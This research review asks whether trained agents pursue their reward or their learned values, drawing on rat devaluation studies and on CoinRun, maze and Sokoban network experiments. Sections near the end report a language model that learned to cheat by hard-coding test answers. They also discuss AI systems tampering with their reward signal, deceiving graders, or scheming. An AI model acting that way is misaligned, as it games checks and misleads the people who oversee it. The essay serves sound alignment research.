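Marklund and colleagues find a likely case of conflation in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues note that a video of the agent shows the learned reward rising as it climbs. The agent can finish the level only once but can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

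The agent on the ladder was pursuing the reward it had been given, and that reward already mixed means with ends. The case shows how we could recognise an agent that treats its learned values as ends, because such an agent would linger at a step towards the goal when it was free to go on. Because the reward was already mixed, though, the case doesn't show that an agent trained on a correct reward will come to behave this way.

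Marklund and colleagues also describe hypothetical cases. An AI therapist might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. In real therapy, these exercises get longer until the patient recovers and no longer needs the therapist. A system that valued the short exercises for their own sake could get more of what it values by repeating them indefinitely. Similarly, if people wanted a system to shut down and it learned to value steps towards shutting down, it might stay on to keep taking them.

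The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. In a large environment, it could be hard to tell whether a system that lingers has mistaken a means for an end, has planned badly, or has not found the way forward.

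## What animals do when reward and learned value come apart

Psychologists have run tests like the altered corridor on rats since at least 1981. They wanted to know why a rat that has earned food by pressing a lever keeps pressing it. One possibility is that the rat wants the food and knows that pressing brings it. Another comes from Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, the principle that reward strengthens the tendency to repeat an action in the same situation. On this account, the food made the rat press without being the rat's goal, which is close to how Turner describes reward in artificial agents.

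Both explanations predict that the rat will press, until the food stops being worth having. An experimenter can arrange this without touching the lever.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not the rats pressed. They taught one group to dislike the food it had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. They then let both groups press the lever but delivered no food.

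The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the other group. A general effect of illness can't explain the difference, because both groups had learned an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

To create such an aversion, experimenters let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The method has changed little. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes five two-day cycles in which each rat received lithium chloride after one food and harmless salt water after the other. The rats had no access to the levers during these cycles.

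The rat becomes ill when there is no lever to press, so if it acts on a stored value, it should press as much as before, like the agent that walked to the blocked exit. But if it remembers which food the lever brings, it can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile. The final test takes place without food so that the rat can't learn a new value from a pellet it now finds disgusting.

Some pressing continued after the treatment. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson recalling in 2016 that he and Adams had suspected this remaining pressing was habit.

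### The effect of longer training

Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it changes when its outcome loses value, and a *habit* if it doesn't. The same action can be either, depending on how much training the animal has had. As Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) recount in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, moderately trained rats press a lever less once the food it earns is devalued, but Adams found in 1982 that extensively trained rats keep pressing.

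Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters only indirectly, by affecting whether the animal experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 20 times gets two. If instead a pellet becomes available at random, a minute after the last one on average, and the next press collects it, the first rat gets about 0.91 pellets a minute and the second about 0.95. The second arrangement favours habits even after limited training. Dickinson thought that overtrained rats form habits for a similar reason, because they press so steadily that they no longer experience the connection.

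The effect of overtraining also has exceptions. Rats that can earn two different foods with two different actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The last action before the food, such as putting the head into the tray where pellets arrive, also stays sensitive, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker.

A habit can weaken quickly once the action produces the unwanted outcome again. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats when no pellets came, but less than the others when pressing produced pellets again. One would expect this if the habit rested on a prediction, which new experience can correct.

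Still, a devaluation test can't show that an overtrained rat consults a stored value. The rat might have only a link from seeing the lever to pressing it, like a policy network running without the critic that helped train it. A rat with a stored value and a rat with only this link would both keep pressing after the food was devalued.

### Planning and caching in one brain

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One plans by searching a tree of possible consequences, and the other looks up cached values. They associated planning with the prefrontal cortex and caching with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain.

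In the model of the experiment, a rat has to press the lever and then enter the food tray. Before devaluation, both systems give each action a value close to 1. When the food becomes worthless, the planning system works backwards from the food's new value of 0 and gives both actions a value of 0. The caching system has stored the two values without any record of the food they stand for, so both stay close to 1.

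Each system also estimates the uncertainty in its own values, and the system with less uncertainty controls the action. Early in training, the planning system's values are less uncertain, because it can use each new experience to revise all of them at once. In the caching system, the effect of a reward spreads back one step at a time, as it did in the corridor. After enough training, the caching system's value for pressing the lever becomes the less uncertain one, because looking up a value avoids the error that each step of planning introduces.

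This also explains the exceptions. Entering the tray takes less planning than pressing the lever, so the planning system keeps control of that action. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less recent experience of each, and the planning system makes better use of limited experience.

When Daw and colleagues simulated the model, it reproduced the pattern in the rats. That is modest support, since they designed the model to explain results they already knew. Experiments with brain damage give better evidence for two systems, because they show that each can control lever pressing without the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

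The planning system's choices follow what the food is worth now, which supports the view that the goal is the reward, while the caching system supports the view that the goal is the learned values. But Daw and colleagues think that both systems serve the same ends and that caching reaches them with less computation. If they are right about how the brain chooses between the systems, it relies on a cached value only when it expects that value to be the better estimate of future reward. This favours treating a habit as an out-of-date estimate, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence about how the brain might make the comparison.

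### What a planning rat knows about its food

A rat that plans still needs to know what the food is worth, and several experiments suggest that it has to taste the food to find out. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson let rats press a lever for sucrose and then made them ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed the lever less.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) had sixteen thirsty rats press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to earn water. In a single later session, the same sequence earned sucrose. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. During the sucrose session, the first group had performed the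 first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 for the other group.

The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats whose illness had been immediate performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action about as often. In another experiment, all the rats were ill immediately after the session, and half of them then tasted sucrose again while the rest got water. Tasting the sucrose reduced the first action but made no difference to the second.

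Balleine and colleagues explain this with two processes. The action furthest from the reward depends on *incentive learning*, which is what the rat has learned by consuming the reward. The action closest to the reward depends on a *Pavlovian* process, in which a cue that predicts an outcome triggers a reaction whether or not the reaction achieves anything.

Experiments on hunger give similar results. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) reports that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their lever pressing in a test without food unless they have already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) concludes that an animal's bodily state changes the value it gives to an action's outcome only after the animal has experienced the outcome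 in that state.

If so, even a goal-directed rat plans using its knowledge of what the lever does and a remembered value for the food, without consulting its reward function. The reward function corrects the remembered value only when the rat eats. In this respect, the rat is more like MuZero, which plans with a learned prediction of reward, than like a planner that has the reward function itself. But the rat's remembered value is for the outcome, not for every situation on the way there, so the rat can still change its whole plan after one taste.

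Researchers disagree about whether rats need to taste the food again. In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that a single illness reduced how often rats performed the action that had earned the food, even without another taste. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without pushing a panel, so the action he measured was closer to the reward. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting makes the planning system's existing estimates more certain, which lets that system take control from the cache. They predict that rats with a disabled caching system won't need the extra taste.

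### A lever that predicted salt

In another type of test, the experimenter changes the animal's bodily state and keeps the outcome the same. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another lever appeared, the rat got sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. Nothing the rats did changed what they received.

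The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day, the levers appeared without salt or sugar.

The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although its salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When they later tasted the salt, they responded as rats do to pleasant tastes. After several days with normal salt levels, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

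### Why a stored value can't do this

Suppose the rat has stored a value of −3 for the salt lever. The injections don't change this value, so the rat should avoid the lever when it next appears. No salt follows the lever in the test, so at a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to −1.5, then to −0.75, and approaches 0 without becoming positive. Dayan and Berridge (2014) note in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that a cached value would still have been negative in the new state.

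The rats had never needed salt, so even if they stored separate values for a lever seen when they needed salt and a lever seen when they didn't, they had no experience from which to learn the first set. Untrained values would give them no reason to prefer the salt lever to the one that predicted nothing, and if they generalised from past experience, they would avoid the salt lever.

A reward function that depends on the state of the body can produce the change, if the rat remembers what the lever predicts. In the setpoint model of hunger and thirst that Juechems and Summerfield extended, reward is the amount by which something brings the body closer to the level it needs. Suppose a squirt adds 3 units of salt. If the rat is already at the right level, its distance from that level goes from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. By the same rule, if the rat's brain registers a shortage of 4 units, the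 distance goes from 4 to 1, so the reward is +3. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) simulated an agent with this general kind of reward, and the agent approached or avoided salt depending on the concentration.

Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). It adds log κ to a cue's learned value, where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20, the new value is −2 + 3.0, or about 1. Multiplying the learned value by κ wouldn't work, because κ is positive and a negative value would stay negative. The addition also has to be specific to salt, or the other levers would have become more attractive too.

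Either way, the rat must remember that the lever means salt, not just that it means something bad. Dayan and Berridge therefore count the reaction as model-based. But it is an unusual kind of planning, because the rats had no memory of salt tasting good. Their brains must have evaluated a remembered taste according to what their bodies needed at that moment. The rats pressing for food seemed unable to do this without tasting the food again.

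The salt experiment is the best evidence here that a reward function can guide behaviour without using a stored value. But the rats were reacting to a cue, not choosing an action for its results. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt, so nibbling it did nothing to meet the rat's need. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats failed to perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it again. They also cite a 1968 study in which deprived rats did press more on a lever that had been a distinctive signal for salt. They acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made the rats more easily attracted to a metal lever.

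### The search for habits in people

Evidence that overtraining turns actions into habits comes mainly from rats. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the same effect in people in 2009. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to induce habits, and at least two other groups have also failed to replicate the 2009 result.

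*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) had more success with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as in rats. But the people who played most eagerly were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more training and rewards. This fits Dickinson's view that the amount of training doesn't matter in itself. An exploratory analysis linked model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour, not with habits. If that holds up, it is a problem for the idea that habits come from cached values.

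*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses in people after one session of about an hour. The first version of the experiment excluded about half the participants. A revised version excluded about 30%, but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable. Nobody has yet checked whether the task measures the same thing as other habit tasks or predicts people's habits in daily life.

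The change from planning to caching with practice is well established in rats, but these failures leave it uncertain in people. The failures don't show that people lack stored values, because a person in a laboratory who has just learned that an outcome is worthless may be paying enough attention to override a habit.

The animal experiments count most heavily against the assumption that an agent's choices all have the same source. In Balleine and colleagues' first experiment, illness made rats perform one action less but did not reduce another, although the same rats performed both for the same drink. Whether a rat's goal is its reward or its learned values may therefore depend on the action and the amount of training.

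## What trained networks do when reward and learned goal come apart

Experimenters can examine a trained network more closely than they can a rat. They can switch off its learning, run it through thousands of situations, and read or overwrite the numbers inside it. But they still need a situation in which the accounts of its goal predict different behaviour.

An experimenter can use the video game CoinRun to test what an agent pursues. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward only for touching a coin. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, next to a wall. The experimenter then switches off learning, moves the coin to the middle of the level and makes the wall passable. If the agent pursues whatever the reward function rewards, it will go to the coin. If it pursues the situations its critic learned to value,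 it may run past the coin and stop at the wall, where the coin used to be. If it learned only to move right, it will run past the coin and through the wall.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expected that before agents could pursue reward itself, they would start pursuing something that had accompanied it in training. That suggests the agent will miss the coin, but it leaves open what the agent will do at the wall.

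### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin in 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal.

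An agent that always runs right will touch many coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind it.

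Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agent with an agent that cannot see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

The experiment shows that the reward function alone does not predict what the agent does in the new levels, but it can't distinguish an agent that is mistaken about where reward is from one that isn't looking for reward. A defender of the reward view could say that the agent wanted reward and expected it at the right-hand end, the only place it had ever found a coin. We would expect such an agent to turn back when it reached the end and got nothing, but this network had no memory and did not receive its rewards as input, so it could not detect that the reward was missing.

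### How much variation changes the goal

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and changing more levels raised that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

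This fits the argument that training weakens a substitute goal once it stops matching the reward perfectly. But in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the substitute lasted longer. A mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse still went to the corner. When the cheese was instead placed randomly within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

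Even an agent that collects coins wherever they are may not be pursuing reward. More varied training places the coin away from the end of the level, but touching the coin still always brings the reward, so the agent's goal could be either the coin or the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote mainly to promote their company's own method for correcting the agent. The method compared the rewarded training scenes with unrewarded scenes from the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "get to the right". Both fitted the original training rewards, so a person had to choose between them. After more training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, although it received no real reward in those levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions got it in 65.42%.

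Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is almost the same as Mikulik's thought experiment about red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, none of which required it to cross the red line first. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

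### A critic that valued the wall

The CoinRun agents had a critic as well as a policy, so Langosco and colleagues could compare the critic's value estimates with the policy's behavior. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference.

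These estimates were poor forecasts in the new levels because reaching the end no longer brought a reward. An agent following them should still have stayed at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. In 114 trials, the agent went straight through every time it reached the wall and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

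So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared the earlier layers of one network. This is strong evidence against treating the critic's values as the goal of an agent trained in this way. The critic had helped to train the policy, but the policy didn't use it to choose actions and had generalised differently. The experiment isn't evidence against treating learned values as the goal of agents like MuZero, which use their value estimates to choose actions.

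A fourth game better supports the view that an agent's goal is the values it has learned. The agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

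An agent that had stored a high value for picking up keys would behave like this, because the value was correct in training and nothing has updated it since. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, it would be treating a means as an end. But a policy with a habit of approaching keys would do the same, and Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour as a learned objective of collecting keys. They suggest the agent learned it partly because keys were easier to obtain than opened chests.

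It is also unclear whether running right is a goal at all. To separate goals from habits, Langosco and colleagues propose calculating how likely it is that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than from a *device*, a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. They tried this on paths they had generated themselves in a grid of squares. The probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for one that headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They report the calculation only for the grid and say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on which rewards and devices one considers likely beforehand, so the method doesn't avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

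The CoinRun agent seems to fall between habit and goal-directed behaviour. It is more flexible than a simple habit, because it gets past obstacles it has never seen. But its behaviour at the open wall gives no sign that any outcome would count as reaching a goal.

### Redirecting the mouse

Turner supervised *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study of one of the maze networks. The network had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

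Always guessing "cheese" would therefore predict the outcome 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances in the maze predicted it 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the routes separated, and it mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. The reward function can't explain this, because only the cheese brings a reward, and its discounted return depends on how many steps the mouse takes, not on the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, and that the network has several goals whose influence depends on the situation. Shard theory would predict this.

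Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which about halfway through has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. To check that the network used them, they replaced these 11 grids with grids recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move where the routes separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

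When Mini and colleagues set one number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. The edit worked best near the route to the top right corner and often failed elsewhere. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

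The edits to the network may have redirected the mouse without changing its goal. The edited numbers seem to encode where the cheese is, and the mouse goes there because of how later layers use that information, which the edits did not change. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and subtracted the difference while the network ran. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and they note that the subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing it. Adding the difference instead, so that it counted twice, did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

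Still, Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of its goals are redundant and distributed, since no single channel accounts for the pursuit of cheese. They also redirected the mouse without changing the reward function or a critic. This favours the view that a policy network's goal is whatever the network encodes, although no one has yet found the part that makes cheese attractive to the mouse.

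### Plans inside a network that has no model

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. They trained it with model-free methods, but it behaved as though it planned ahead. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

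In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a DRC network plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues found the plans by training *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait. In individual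 puzzles, they could watch the network extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and replace a route that turned out to be blocked.

They then changed the agent's plans by editing the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and made the network represent the short route as one the agent would never use and the long route as the one it would take. With these edits in the last layer, the agent walked the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. When they edited the planned route of a box instead, the agent pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of cases. Edits of a similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% of cases for the agent's route and 4.1% for the box's.

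So the network represents its future actions, and these representations control what it does. The experiment doesn't show that extra steps have no effect on which plan the network chooses, because marking the short route as unused might have made it seem unavailable. Bush and colleagues also looked for representations of future moves and pushes, not of reward or value, so their results don't show what the network uses to evaluate a plan.

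In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another DRC network directly, without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent the paths of boxes, the agent or both. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they changed the box-movement channels to make the agent take a different action of their choosing, it did so in 86.3% of cases.

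Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds a plan. It starts short path segments at boxes and targets, and its learned connections extend them one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers understood this process well enough to get an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, by multiplying the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4.

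They compare the numbers in these channels to action values, since each number indicates how good it would be to push a box in a given direction, and information about targets and obstacles spreads along the path much as reward spreads through the corridor. But every step in Sokoban subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, so action values should be lower on longer routes. The numbers in the channels do not fall with the length of the path, so they leave out this part of the reward.

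The network nevertheless usually takes the shorter route, because it finishes planning that route first. Suppose one route to a target is 6 squares long and another is 10, and in each round the network extends both routes by one square from each end. The short route joins up after three rounds and the long one after five, by which time the network has usually settled on the short one. The short route yields 0.4 more reward, but the network does not compare the two rewards. Knowing this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take the longer of two routes.

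They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs harmlessly from the correct one for its reward. Their evidence is the most detailed yet in this debate, but it doesn't fully fit any of the three views. The network has plans and something like values, but those values aren't correct for its reward. They think its critic, the output that estimates state value, probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic calculates value from the plan, whereas a planner like AlphaZero uses its critic to choose a plan.

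The study found channels for targets but none for the reward signal. The network may still represent that signal, because 21 of the channels had no clear interpretation. In ordinary Sokoban, the agent gets its reward by putting boxes on targets, so the puzzles don't show which of the two it would choose if they conflicted.

### Why cheating does not show that reward is the goal

In CoinRun, the agent did the wrong thing and got little reward. A language model that games its specification, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that the program passes its tests, also does the wrong thing but gets high reward. This seems to suggest that reward was the model's goal.

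But a model would cheat in the same way if its goal were to pass the tests or to satisfy the user at first glance, or if it had a habit of writing such programs because training had rewarded them. These motives lead to different behavior only if the model can get the reward without passing the tests, or pass the tests without getting the reward. Researchers have added to the confusion by using "reward hacking" both for cheating on a task and for interfering with the reward signal.

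The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner points out that if a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating descriptions of how AI systems think from its training data. It might also pursue reward as a means to something else.

In August 2025, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's username) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training can increase cheating even when it never reinforces a cheating answer. They had a model answer programming problems under instructions that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest answers, and trained the model on those answers without the instructions. The model then cheated more than before, and this could happen even on the kinds of problems used in training.

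*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* favours the explanation that the honest answers came with reasoning unusually concerned with the tests, and that training strengthened this reasoning along with the answers. If so, the result supports Turner's claim that training strengthens the thoughts that led to a success, whatever they were about. But the reasoning was less suspicious than this suggests. According to an author's comment on the paper, only half of the examples mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that one of the tests was wrong. The method is also a simplified stand-in for reinforcement learning, because it trains a model to imitate selected answers. Still, the result shows that a model may cheat even if training never rewarded cheating.

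### When training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a mathematical model to predict when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. The post's hypothesis is that more diverse training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even reasoning that is very rare at first can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when initial frequency and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales.

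A simpler calculation than the post's shows how such a line could arise. Suppose an AI system practises each kind of task 1,000 times and always succeeds. In 99% of attempts it uses a method that works only for that kind of task, and in 1% it works out what will be rewarded and does that. Each success strengthens the method that produced it. After training, each specialised method has 990 successes behind it. Reasoning about reward has only 10 from each kind of task, but with 100 kinds of task it has 1,000 in total, which makes it stronger than any specialised method. If the system had reasoned about reward a tenth as often, in 0.1% of attempts, it would have needed ten times as many kinds of task for that reasoning to become the strongest method.

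This depends on success in one task strengthening the same reasoning in all the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes the same point and adds that systems that reason about reward may also improve faster, because that reasoning could lead them to try effective strategies and apply what they learn in one task to the next.

Following instructions would succeed on every kind of task, just as reasoning about reward would. If the system initially followed them in 10% of attempts, it would collect 100 successes per kind of task that way, compared with 10 from reward-seeking, and more diversity would never close the gap. Turner's argument about selection therefore still applies when the tasks are diverse. Reward-seeking would need some other advantage, such as graders whose mistakes it can exploit.

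The same reward can also produce different solutions depending on starting conditions. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how strategies that a model happens to try early can get stronger and crowd out the rest. All this theory identifies conditions to look for in experiments, but it isn't evidence that any existing language model pursues reward.

### What would count as a reward optimizer

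Turner has published conditions under which he would accept that his prediction was wrong. A credible published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning choosing between increasing its reward signal without doing the task and doing the task without increasing the signal. The system must choose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. This preference must come from ordinary training, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the signal, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

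He made a further prediction about the cause. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the system hadn't simply picked up the idea that AI systems seek reward. They could do this by replicating the result in a model trained without any text about AI, by removing that idea from the model, or by showing in some other credible way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

None of the experiments described here meets these conditions. The coin, maze and Sokoban agents never had a choice between the task and the signal. The language model in the August 2025 experiment cheated on tests, behavior that Turner excludes, and *Physics of RL* is about a mathematical model. In the evidence Turner cites, language models have rarely tampered with their own reward. But he notes that an AI system could pursue reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score highest,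 and that nobody has a reliable test for this.

A result that met the conditions would still leave open several accounts of the system's goal, because it would choose the signal under each of them. The system might want the signal for its own sake. It might follow learned values that correctly predict how much reward it would get by tampering. Or it might be a schemer that wants a high score only because the score protects some other aim.

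Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and learns to overwrite that number without winning. The game is still not a win by the original rule, so the program would be pursuing the signal rather than the outcome that the reward function was written to pick out. Such a result could count against one version of the reward view.

If no system ever met the conditions, it would be just as unclear whether an agent's goal is its reward function or its learned state values. An agent that followed its critic to the wall, one that ran through the wall, and one that planned how to move boxes to targets could all fail Turner's test. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare what the critic values with what the policy does, or edit the network and see which change redirects the agent.
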